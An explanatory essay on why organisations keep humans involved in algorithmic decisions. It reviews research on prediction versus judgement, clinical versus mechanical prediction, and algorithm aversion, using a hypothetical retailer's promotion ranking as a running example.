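# What human involvement is meant to add to algorithmic decisions in organisations

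## What is a human meant to add to an algorithmic decision?

In an algorithmic decision, software uses data to decide, or largely decide, something about a person or an operation. Firms use such decisions to screen job applicants, assign tasks, rate performance, set pay and prices, forecast demand and choose whom to dismiss. Courts and public agencies use them too, for instance when a judge receives a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. When software does work that managers used to do, such as assigning tasks or rating staff, the practice is usually called algorithmic management.

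Organisations commonly keep people involved in algorithmic decisions for three reasons. Those affected may resist a decision that comes from software. The decision may call for ethical judgement and personal treatment. And a model trained on past data may fail when something new happens. These are separate problems, and the same person doing the same thing may not be able to solve them all.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses a model to rank its staff for promotion to shop manager. The deputies and assistants on the list are the decision subjects, the people the decision is about. The regional manager, who can choose whether to follow the list, is the decision user. She may distrust the list because it leaves out what she knows about her shops, while a deputy may dislike it because no person looked at his work. So a study of how readily managers follow a score reveals little about whether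 employees think the score is fair.

### How a model learns to predict

In the 1960s and 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers mostly had human experts write rules for programs to follow, as the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb recount in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). These programs played good chess and guided robots in tightly controlled factories, but by the 1980s it was clear that they could not cope with messier settings. Machine learning, the approach behind the recent advances, starts from data instead. People recognise a familiar face easily but struggle to explain how, so they cannot write a rule for it. A program given many pictures labelled with names can find the patterns that go with each name. Agrawal and colleagues call this prediction, meaning the use of information one has to generate information one lacks. Prediction in this sense includes guessing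 whether a card payment is fraudulent, as well as forecasting the future.

At the retailer, analysts collect the records of everyone the firm has promoted to shop manager over ten years. Each record holds what the firm knew before the promotion, such as sales, appraisal scores, length of service and availability for late shifts. It also holds an outcome, for example the growth of the shop's sales in the new manager's first year. A learning procedure adjusts the weight on each fact until the model's estimates come close to the recorded outcomes. The analysts then test the model on records they set aside, and if it does well, they use it to score each current employee.

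A firm's model for choosing shop managers can use only facts that someone recorded. It has no outcomes for people the firm passed over, so it cannot show how well they would have managed a shop. Somebody also had to choose sales growth as the outcome, rather than staff turnover or customer complaints, and more data would not have settled that choice.

### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal and colleagues separate the two parts of a decision formally. A decision maker picks an action x from a set X of possible actions. The payoff, u(x, θ), depends on the action and on θ, a state of the world that the decision maker does not yet know and that has some probability distribution F(θ). A prediction is a signal s that turns those starting probabilities into better informed ones, F(θ | s). The decision maker then solves

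max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ | s),

which means choosing the action with the highest expected payoff in the light of the signal. Standard decision theory takes the payoff function u as known. Agrawal and colleagues drop that assumption. Judgement, in their narrow sense, is the work of finding out what each action would be worth in each state, and it costs time and effort.

One example is a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. If it has only a probability of fraud, it also has to know how bad it is to refuse an honest customer and how bad it is to approve a fraudulent payment. The same applies in radiology. A program might report that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign, a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 percent chance of not being real. The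 physician still has to decide whether to do a biopsy, and for that someone must know the value of doing one, and of doing nothing, in each of those three cases.

A made-up example, based on the simplest version of their model, shows how the two parts depend on each other. The retailer can leave an acting manager in charge of a shop, which is worth 6, or promote a deputy, which is worth either 10 or 0. The deputy is equally likely to turn out to favour speed or care. The firm has not worked out what it needs, so each style is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. Promotion then has an expected worth of 5, and the firm keeps the acting manager. A perfect forecast that the deputy will favour speed does not change the decision, because speed may still be worth 10 or 0. If the firm instead works out that speed is worth 10 and care 0, but has no forecast, promotion is still worth 5 on average and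 the firm still declines it. With both the forecast and that conclusion, the firm promotes the deputy if the forecast is speed and keeps the acting manager if it is care, for an average of 8.

In this sense, Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement are complements, as long as judgement is not too difficult. But Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that better prediction makes some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less, and that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have made the decision better.

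The 2019 chapter assumes that only people can supply judgement, on the grounds that no AI could work out a utility function that resides with humans, except in rudimentary experiments in closed environments. That argument is somewhat weaker now that language models can generate opinions on almost any question of value. Inside a firm, the remaining argument is mostly about standing, meaning whose payoffs should count and who answers for them.

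### Why firms use algorithms at all

The case for statistical rules is much older than machine learning. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, define the clinical method as thinking the facts over informally, perhaps in discussion with colleagues, and the mechanical method as using a fixed procedure, such as an equation. Meehl found twenty studies that compared the two, and the mechanical method was at least as accurate in all but one (Aegisdottir, 2006). In a 1996 preface, quoted by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that later comparisons overwhelmingly came out the same way.

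Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found a modest average advantage for mechanical prediction, which was about 10 percent more accurate than clinical prediction. It was substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The closest evidence for firms comes from *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), in which Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues gathered 25 samples from 17 studies of employees and students. The experts always had all the information the formulas had, and in many comparisons they had more. The researchers measured how closely each method's predictions correlated with later outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For job performance the formulas reached .44 and the experts .28. For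 advancement the figures were .42 and .36, and for performance in training .31 and .16. The strictest correction for a formula's tendency to fit its original sample too well closed the gap for two of the five outcomes studied but reversed it for none. For a firm that hires about 30 percent of its applicants, they estimate that having experts rather than a formula combine the information on applicants loses a quarter of the improvement in hiring that the selection system could bring.

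Experts who know the job and the organisation predict less accurately than a formula given the same facts, which Kuncel and colleagues attribute to inconsistency. An assessor gives past achievements great weight for one candidate and little for the next, and these changes in weighting are usually errors. Earlier research even found that a formula that imitates an expert's average weighting predicts better than the expert does. This evidence suggests that people gather information well but combine it badly.

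These studies have two limits. Many of the formulas were plain averages of test scores, so the findings favour consistent rules in general but don't show that any particular piece of modern software works well. The studies also measure accuracy against an outcome chosen in advance, so an expert who thinks the firm is rewarding the wrong thing would score badly even if she were right.

### Four obstacles in personnel work

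Tambe, Cappelli and Yakubovich (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Resources Management*, identified four challenges in using data science to manage personnel: the complexity of HR phenomena, small data sets, accountability for fairness and other ethical and legal constraints, and adverse reactions from employees.

A model needs a right answer to learn from, but firms find it hard to define a good employee, especially when so much work happens in teams. They also have little data. An advertiser collects millions of clicks, whereas a firm that wants to know why people leave may have one data point per employee. Some firms discard applicants' details after hiring them, so they cannot compare those details with later performance.

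Accountability is a problem because such a model relies on past data. If the people who did well in the past were white men, Cappelli observed, an algorithm will recommend more of them. Removing gender from the data may not help, since other facts, such as which college courses someone took, can correlate with it. The fault is also hard to see, because newer models combine everything into one number that is difficult to break down. A generation ago, a hiring manager had perhaps five scores from five tests and could say which of them had decided the matter.

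Cappelli imagined an algorithm that makes the weekend rota and schedules an employee for two Saturdays in a row. The employee asks, "Who do I complain to?" The supervisor did not make the rota and cannot change it, so she cannot admit that it was unfair and promise to make up for it next week, as supervisors ordinarily do. Cappelli worries that this weakens employees' relationship with their direct supervisor, which shapes much of how they feel about their employer.

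These four obstacles correspond only loosely to the three reasons for keeping people involved. Employee reactions are a problem of acceptance. Small data sets relate to the weakness in handling new events, because a small set contains few unusual cases. Accountability mainly concerns values, but it also affects acceptance, since an employee who suspects unfairness and can get no explanation will object to both. Complexity concerns partly values and partly information, because the firm has not settled what it wants from an employee and its records miss much of what the employee does.

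Tambe and colleagues proposed responding with causal reasoning, randomisation and experiments, and contributions from employees. Only the last concerns who takes part in the decision. They made these proposals before text-generating systems spread in personnel work. Nyberg, Jeong and colleagues, including Tambe and Yakubovich, review that subject in *A Brave New World of Human Resources Research* (2025).

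### Where a person can come in

People can be involved before the software scores anyone. At the retailer, someone chooses sales growth as the outcome and decides that availability for late shifts may count but attendance may not. Economists call this judgement, and the research on prediction is compatible with it. Kuncel and colleagues themselves suggest that where data are scarce, a firm can have experts set the weights in a formula, preferably by pooling the views of several. The formula then applies those weights the same way to everyone.

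The regional manager can take part in an individual decision in several ways. She may treat the ranking as advice, consider it alongside whatever else she knows, and make her own choice. She may only approve, in which case the top name goes forward unless she objects. Or she may override the ranking and make a different decision. Engineers and lawyers use the term "human in the loop" for a person who must approve an output, or may change it, before it takes effect. The term covers both a manager who spends an hour on each candidate and one who clicks through forty names in a morning. Some laws require human oversight, which gives a firm a reason to keep the second manager even if she never changes anything.

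People also have work to do after the decision. Someone has to tell a deputy that she lost the post because she scored 86 and a colleague scored 92, and explain what the scores mean. Tambe told Knowledge at Wharton that designers in medicine were thinking about how to separate making a decision from delivering it: an algorithm might make the decision, but a person should probably tell the patient's family. Explaining a result doesn't change it. A person hearing an appeal needs the authority to change the result and enough access to the reasons behind it to know when to do so, and Cappelli's supervisor had neither.

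### One ranking and three complaints

Three of the retailer's employees object to the promotion list.

The first employee's problem is one of acceptance. She doesn't dispute being placed second and would have accepted it from her regional manager, but she resents being ranked by software. A more accurate model wouldn't help her. She might be content if a person had made the decision, sat down with her to explain it, or at least heard her out.

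A deputy with small children lost marks because he cannot work late shifts. The criterion may well predict sales growth, and every entry in his record may be correct, but he can still object that a firm should not hold a parent back for this. The dispute is then about what the firm values. A courteous explanation would not make the decision fairer. The remedy has to come from whoever sets the goal and chooses the criteria.

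The last complaint concerns a shop that a flood closed for six weeks. Its sales collapsed, and so did the score of the deputy who ran the clean-up. The regional manager knows about the flood, but the model's data do not include it. The flood is therefore private information, meaning a relevant fact that a person has and the algorithm lacks. Critics say that formulas cannot keep up with events. Kuncel and colleagues reply that what a job demands changes slowly, that a linear formula keeps most of its power unless a weight flips from positive to negative, and that an expert who spots a change can always put new weights into the formula. This reply is persuasive about gradual change in a shop manager's work, but it is less useful here because the weights may be good and the sales figure is misleading. The case is much like the broken leg that Meehl himself allowed as an exception. The regional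 manager could correct the score by overriding it, but a clerk who had never met the deputy could also correct it by entering the closure dates, if the model had a place for them.

Suppose the retailer responds to all three cases by requiring the regional manager to approve every promotion. She will probably correct for the flooded shop if she remembers the flood and has time to act on it, but the same power lets her move a favourite up the list. The employee who resents the software may be satisfied if she believes the manager really weighed her case, and more annoyed than before if she learns that the manager approved the result without considering it. The deputy with small children gains nothing unless the manager also has the authority to disregard late shifts. If head office were willing to give the manager that authority, it could drop the late-shift criterion for everybody.

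## Do people prefer decisions made by humans?

The retailer's employee who came second would have accepted the result from her manager but resented it from software. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for a preference for a human's decision or advice over an algorithm's that is as good or better, and algorithm appreciation for a preference for the algorithm. Experiments have found plenty of both, and the findings of the two papers that opened the dispute conflict less than their titles suggest.

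### Aversion and appreciation in the laboratory

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with nearly 2,400 participants. In three of them, people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and forecast how well real MBA students had done, using eight facts such as test scores, essay quality and work experience. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts. In the other two, online workers estimated how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Before the forecasts that counted towards a bonus, participants in four of the studies saw the model's results, a human's results, both or neither. They then chose whether to base their cash bonus on the model's forecasts or the human's. The human was usually the participant, but in one study was a stranger.

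The model forecast better than people in both tasks. Its forecasts correlated .53 with real outcomes in the MBA task, compared with .16 for people's forecasts, and .92 compared with .69 in the airline task. But in all four studies, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Most of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model outperform the human (610 of 741 across the five studies). Even they tended to choose the model less often than participants who had not seen its results, although in one airline study that difference could have been due to chance. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not significantly put people off the human.

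Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people advice instead. Participants made an estimate, received a number as advice, and could then revise. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

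In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. When 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and then received advice, they moved 45 percent of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and 30 percent of the way towards other people's. The figures were 37 and 21 percent for forecasts of song rankings, and 38 and 26 percent for guesses about romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic attraction result, and on average the researchers expected human advice to have more influence. In another experiment, participants could choose their adviser, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm over another participant.

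These results are consistent, because Logg's participants had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. Logg and colleagues also point out that participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. The 2015 paper therefore shows how people lose confidence in an algorithm, and later writers overstate its findings when they cite it as evidence of a general distrust.

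People preferred the algorithm's advice to that of strangers with no special knowledge. This preference weakened when they chose between the algorithm and their own estimate, which may reflect overconfidence more than any view about algorithms, since people discount advice from humans too. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The retailer's regional manager, who knows her shops and has her own opinion of each deputy, is more like these professionals than like someone guessing a stranger's weight.

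### When the preference reverses

A meta-analysis pools many studies, so it needs a common unit for results on different scales. The usual one is Cohen's d:

d = (average response to AI − average response to the human) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. A negative d means that people favour the human. Suppose employees rate the fairness of a decision on a seven-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A d of −0.5 then means that the AI's average rating is 0.75 points lower than the human's. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the human will be higher than a random rating of the AI about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if people had no preference. With a d of −0.2, the figure is about 56 percent.

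Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people consider whether AI is more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for treating someone as an individual. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales. For skin cancer, however, patients often want a doctor even when the software is more accurate, because they feel that their circumstances are unique (MIT Sloan, *Why our minds sometimes say no*, 2025). On this theory, the retailer's staff might welcome a model that orders stock but object to one that ranks them.

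The figure of −0.50 covers several different situations. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also divides the studies at the median rating for capability and for personal treatment, with these average values of d:

| | Less need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rated AI capability | +0.20 | −0.36 |
| Lower rated AI capability | −0.70 | −0.40 |

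In the bottom row, many people may be choosing the decision maker they believe is better. Qin and colleagues count any preference for humans as aversion, whereas the narrower definition counts it only when the algorithm is at least as good. The top right cell comes closest to meeting the narrower definition, and its value of −0.36 is a moderate preference for humans.

The theory concerns what people believe, but coders who read about each task rated capability and personal treatment, not the participants themselves. The results also vary widely within each cell. Even in the favourable cell, the range that should contain about 80 percent of comparable new studies runs from −0.26 to 0.66, so a firm that meets both conditions could still face resistance. The newest article in the pool dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

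Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) make a different distinction in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*: people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective than with tasks that seem objective. Earlier studies reviewed by Logg and colleagues support this, since people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes. But Logg's own participants preferred the algorithm even on romantic attraction. According to Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation*, Castelo and colleagues suggest that Logg's participants were deciding for other people, while participants in studies that found aversion were deciding for themselves. That could explain the matchmaking result, but not easily those for the photograph or the song chart, where participants weren't deciding for anyone else.

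Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate how far each task involved emotions, then grouped the studies by emotion and AI capability. Where capability was high, d was 0.18 for emotional tasks and 0.07 for unemotional ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. Where capability was low, d was −0.50 for emotional tasks and −0.53 for unemotional ones. This does not refute Castelo and colleagues, because a subjective task need not be emotional. But it suggests that people object less to the emotional nature of a task than to software they think will handle it badly.

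### Why the averages differ

Two other meta-analyses report smaller averages. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results on consumers from two decades of experiments and found an average d of −0.21. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies and found −0.15. Qin's −0.50 leaves out the studies most favourable to AI, so neither figure is directly comparable with it. Weighting the four cells of the table by their number of samples gives a rough overall average of −0.26. All three reviews therefore find a fairly small average preference for humans, but results vary widely between studies. In Li and colleagues' data, individual results range from −2.04 to 1.53, and about a quarter are above 0.26.

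People's preferences depend partly on which human the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues compared it with strangers. In an earlier study they describe, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than when it came from a computer. This may reflect a preference for expertise rather than for humans in general. Similarly, employees at the retailer who trust their regional manager may answer differently from those who think she has favourites.

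People's responses also depend on the name and form of the technology. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded more negatively to robots than to AI assistants or plain algorithms, and Li and colleagues found lower acceptance of AI with human-like features. Qin and colleagues, however, found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, and the reviews don't resolve this conflict. Most personnel decisions, such as promotion rankings, don't involve a physical robot, so the conflict matters for them mainly because studies of robots shift the averages. Qin's pool includes studies of restaurant robots, driverless cars and computer-written news alongside field experiments on algorithmic work assignment.

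Researchers also study different tasks, and responses vary between them. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal* reports that the Zehnle study found the most negative responses in areas such as transport, law and social welfare, and the least negative in operations and management. These were consumers' reactions, so the finding for management may not hold for employees. A customer who doesn't mind an algorithm running a warehouse may mind one that decides her own pay. Li and colleagues classed both hiring and court decisions as morally relevant tasks. After allowing for other differences between studies, they found that acceptance was about 0.20 lower for such tasks, about 0.23 lower where the task involved sensitive personal data, and about 0.34 lower when AI carried out a decision than when it only advised.

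Li and colleagues tested whether acceptance rose when users took part in the process, for example by supplying data or adjusting how the system worked. They found no reliable difference. This provides little evidence about the effect of having a manager review decisions about other people, but it is evidence against the idea that any human participation will increase acceptance.

Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by 0.02 a year, so an average of −0.15 would take seven or eight years to disappear at that pace. Zehnle and colleagues report that consumers' judgements of AI's competence and performance have come close to neutral in the most recent studies. Feelings may be changing more slowly than those judgements. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, still found stronger aversion in luxury and high-stakes travel, but weaker or even reversed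 aversion in standardised hotels and in highly embarrassing situations, where guests may be glad that no person is judging them.

### Attitudes and behaviour

The meta-analyses do not find less aversion to algorithms in studies of behaviour than in studies of attitudes, so they do not support the idea that people say they distrust algorithms but use them anyway. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. In Li's data, the simple averages were −0.12 for attitudes and −0.17 for behaviour, too close to distinguish. Once the researchers allowed for other features of the studies, acceptance was about 0.27 lower in behaviour than in attitudes.

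But much of this "behaviour" is hypothetical, and a manager would not recognise it as behaviour. Li and colleagues include intentions to use AI, and they class 280 of their 287 results as coming from hypothetical scenarios. At least 153 of the 160 behavioural results must therefore come from such scenarios. A participant who imagines an illness and selects "doctor" faces no consequences from that choice.

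Other evidence suggests that real consequences weaken the preference for humans. Li and colleagues found that acceptance of algorithms was about 0.36 higher when participants could earn extra for doing well. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic studies. Li and colleagues had only seven results from real settings, too few to show whether realism made a difference. Money does not remove the preference entirely. Dietvorst's participants could earn a bonus, but many who had seen the model make errors gave up money by betting on the human.

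Surveys that ask people to choose between a human and an algorithm also find no fixed preference. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people split about equally across a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not shift at all. *Worse Than Human?* (2022), a law journal article, reports a survey in which people often preferred the algorithm. The costs and benefits to them of each option affected their choice more than its accuracy did, and they tended to stay with the default.

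A consumer who accepts an algorithm in return for a lower price benefits personally. When the retailer automates its promotion list, the firm keeps the savings, and a deputy who loses the post is worse off. If consumers in surveys accept algorithms largely because they benefit personally, those surveys will overstate how willing employees are to accept them.

Most of these studies also give participants a choice that employees lack. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, from decision makers, who must choose whether to follow it. The regional manager is a decision maker. The deputy is neither, because the ranking concerns his own career and he cannot decline it.

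## Why do people resist decisions made by algorithms?

People may prefer a human's decision because they expect it to be more accurate. They may also want something other than accuracy, such as a say in the result or someone to hold responsible. More accurate software addresses only the first reason. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists twelve causes of resistance, several of which combine both kinds of reason.

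### Harsher judgement of errors

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing each make a mistake. For example, a driver may stop trusting a satnav that sends him into a traffic jam, although he would forgive himself for the same mistake. The researchers use a similar example to explain their results.

Participants chose which forecaster to bet on and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. In the first MBA study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet people's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's in the MBA studies, and 90 to 97 percent larger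 in the airline studies.

People may resist algorithms partly because they have unrealistic expectations of them. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right. They expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got only 2. Participants in four of the studies also rated humans better than the model at learning from mistakes, which would make a model's errors look permanent. These ratings were exploratory, and the studies didn't test whether the belief caused the loss of confidence.

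A wish for perfect forecasts does not explain the results, because every group in the larger airline study thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right. Among participants who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 63 percent of those who had not seen its errors bet on it, compared with 55 percent of those who had.

More than half of that second group still chose the model after seeing it err. Other participants rejected it without having seen any errors, and Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that resistance must also have other causes. Harsher judgement of errors also requires that people can see the errors. The retailer's regional manager can see that a demand forecast was wrong when the shelves are empty, but nobody finds out how well a passed-over deputy would have run the shop. Harsher judgement therefore explains resistance to forecasting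 software better than it explains resistance to promotion rankings.

### Preferring a riskier forecaster

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, which found that each further unit of forecasting error bothers people less than the one before. An increase in error from 0 to 5 feels much worse than an increase from 20 to 25. Dietvorst and Bharti call this diminishing sensitivity to error, and it can make people prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one.

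Dietvorst and Bharti expect people to reject even the best possible algorithm where outcomes are hard to predict, because each extra unit of error adds less dissatisfaction than the one before. Suppose dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error, and a model's forecast of demand for a product is always 9 units out. Dissatisfaction with the model is then always √9 = 3. A regional manager who is exactly right half the time and 25 units out the other half has a larger average error, 12.5, but average dissatisfaction with her forecasts is only (√0 + √25) / 2 = 2.5, so people would choose her. If demand were easier to predict and the model missed by only 4, dissatisfaction with it would fall to 2 and people would choose the model.

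Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes another experiment in which participants kept their own forecasts even though they believed an algorithm would do better than they would. They had learned that the algorithm usually missed their performance goal. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the human.

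The theory that people have diminishing sensitivity to error applies to any choice between an erratic forecaster and a steady one. Someone with this sensitivity should also prefer an erratic human to a steady one, and an erratic algorithm to a steady human. When the choice is between a human and an algorithm, the theory explains a preference for the human only if the human has a real chance of making a very good forecast. Because it concerns people choosing a forecaster, it does little to explain why an employee minds being judged by software.

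### Individual circumstances

Patients reject medical AI because they worry that it will neglect what is unique about them, according to the summary in *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) of a study by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019). This worry is called uniqueness neglect. A patient can accept that the software is right about most people and still doubt that it is right about her, so high average accuracy may not reassure her.

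Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied that patients prefer AI as long as it is better than the human provider. They complained that researchers too often present aversion to AI as though no advantage could outweigh it. Sunstein and Gaffe cite some evidence that concerns about uniqueness contribute more to aversion in the United States than in countries with different values.

The belief that an algorithm must treat everyone as average is sometimes false. Sunstein and Gaffe describe an experiment by Yeomans and colleagues (2019) in which an algorithm was better than friends and family at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. It matched each person with others who had similar taste, but it had many ratings to work with. The retailer has far fewer promotions to learn from, and a deputy with an unusual career may have nobody similar in the records.

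Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) examined a related belief they call algorithmic reductionism, the belief that an algorithm reduces a person to numbers. People can hold this belief without thinking they are unusual. For example, a deputy with an ordinary record may feel that appraisal scores and sales figures leave out how he treats his staff.

He could mean that the missing facts make the decision less accurate. The firm could respond by collecting more data or by showing that those facts do not improve its predictions. He could also mean that a firm should not treat a person as a row of figures, even when the figures lead to the right decision. Both complaints also apply to a manager who reads only the scores, but employees may expect a manager to look further.

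### Moral decisions

*People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) attributes this aversion to people seeing machines as mindless, according to Schaap and Bosse's summary. On this view, a decision about someone's freedom or medical treatment needs a decision maker who can understand and feel what is at stake. A person who thinks this can accept that software predicts reoffending better than a judge does and still object to software deciding on bail.

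People do not object in every case. Schaap and Bosse cite the same paper among experiments in which people favoured whichever decision maker promised better results, and among those in which people accepted the algorithm more readily when humans had more influence over the decision. The experiments were also done before most people had talked to a chatbot, so people may now be less sure that software has no mind.

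Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that the objection may be a moral heuristic, a quick rule of thumb that can misfire. They worry about what other researchers call the tragedy of algorithm aversion. If people resist algorithms most in grave decisions, and algorithms are more accurate there, the resistance does the most harm where mistakes are most serious. This argument is strong if the only aim is to avoid mistakes, but weaker if part of the aim is for a person to take responsibility for locking someone up.

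### Opacity

People usually have some idea where a friend's advice comes from, but an algorithm may give them only a score. In the joke experiment, participants became more willing to use the algorithm once they had a better idea of how it worked. *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023) also found a large shift towards the algorithm after people read a very brief account of its data. But such an account also suggests that the algorithm is well informed, so people may have shifted more because they expected it to be accurate than because they were relieved to understand it.

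Other results suggest that opacity matters less than its critics assume. Logg and colleagues' participants followed algorithmic advice without seeing how the algorithm produced it. According to Schaap and Bosse, Nussberger and colleagues (2022) found that people put accuracy first when they had to trade it off against an explanation.

Explanations can also make decisions worse, because people who think they understand an algorithm are more ready to overrule it. Sunstein and Gaffe set this out as a sum:

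overall accuracy = (share decided by algorithm × its accuracy) + (share decided by people × their accuracy).

Suppose managers are right 70 percent of the time and an algorithm 80 percent. If managers use the algorithm for half their decisions, overall accuracy is 75 percent. Now suppose an explanation of the algorithm persuades them to use it for 70 percent of decisions, but they wrongly overrule it often enough to cut accuracy in those cases to 76 percent. Overall accuracy falls to 74.2 percent, even though the managers like the algorithm better. Sunstein and Gaffe consider the net effect of explanations in practice an open question.

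### Loss of control

People may want to decide for themselves, even if their decisions are worse. Schaap and Bosse tested this in three experiments with British and other online participants. The abstract gives a total of 841 people, but the three samples add up to 631.

In the first experiment, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. With each option, participants had either the final say or no say over the investment, and the expected return was either 3 or 21 percent. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The average was 3.75, which did not differ reliably from the midpoint of 4. The algorithm's return accounted for about 26 percent of the variation in answers and the expert's for 20 percent. Participants' control over each option accounted for 2 percent or less.

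In the second experiment, 210 people each had a real pound to invest. Returns mattered about as much as before, and control had no reliable effect. A pound is a small stake, though, and people may care more about controlling their savings.

In the third experiment, 210 people imagined a dating service in which an algorithm or a human expert picked their date, with 75 or 95 percent accuracy. Control mattered more than accuracy. Control over the algorithm's choice accounted for 15 percent of the variation and the algorithm's accuracy for 10 percent. For the expert, the figures were 13 and 8 percent. Participants clearly preferred the algorithm when only it gave them the final say, with an average of 5.55, compared with 2.22 when only the expert did.

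The average was 3.10 when both options gave participants the final say and 3.11 when neither did. Participants leaned slightly towards the human in both cases, and losing control did not make the human more attractive. They wanted control over their dates whether a human or an algorithm might take it from them. In practice, people may blame algorithms for this loss of control because firms often introduce them without giving anyone a say. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that even slight control over an algorithm's forecasts makes people more willing to use it.

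These experiments describe a customer's situation better than an employee's. A deputy never had the final say over his own promotion, even when the regional manager decided alone, but he could talk to her and try to change her mind.

### Why decision users override

The regional manager has another reason to depart from the ranking, because her own boss is judging her. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models this situation with a worker who must predict which of two equally likely outcomes will happen, such as whether a new shop will succeed or fail. The worker has some information of his own, and both he and his boss see the algorithm's prediction.

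Half the workers are skilled, and their own information is right with probability v_H. For the less skilled half the probability is v_L, and for the algorithm it is α, where

v_L < α < v_H.

Each worker knows whether he is skilled, but the boss does not. After the boss learns the outcome, she revises her estimate of how likely the worker is to be skilled, and the worker wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

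The firm would like skilled workers to use their own information and less skilled workers to follow the algorithm. Weitzner shows that this arrangement cannot last. In his example, v_L is 0.55, α is 0.60 and v_H is 0.62. If everyone did what the firm wanted, only skilled workers would ever contradict the algorithm. The boss would then be certain that anyone who contradicted it was skilled, even if his prediction turned out wrong. A worker who agreed with the algorithm and was right would do much worse. In that case all the less skilled workers would have agreed with it, but only 62 percent of the skilled ones, so the boss would put his chance of being skilled at

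0.62 / (0.62 + 1) ≈ 0.38.

A less skilled worker would therefore gain by overriding the algorithm.

If less skilled workers always used their own information, however, overriding the algorithm would no longer set skilled workers apart. The boss would judge workers mainly on whether they were right, and a less skilled worker would do slightly better by following the more accurate algorithm. In the stable result, less skilled workers therefore sometimes follow the algorithm and sometimes override it when their own information conflicts with it. In Weitzner's example, they follow it in only about 1.5 percent of such conflicts. Workers' predictions are then right 58.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 60 percent for the algorithm alone and 61 percent if everyone did what the firm wanted.

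Skilled workers override an algorithm when they know better, but less skilled workers also override it to appear skilled. Their boss cannot tell which reason a worker had. This problem is worse when the algorithm is less accurate, as long as it is still more accurate than the less skilled workers. Skilled workers then disagree with it more often, so overriding it looks more like a sign of skill.

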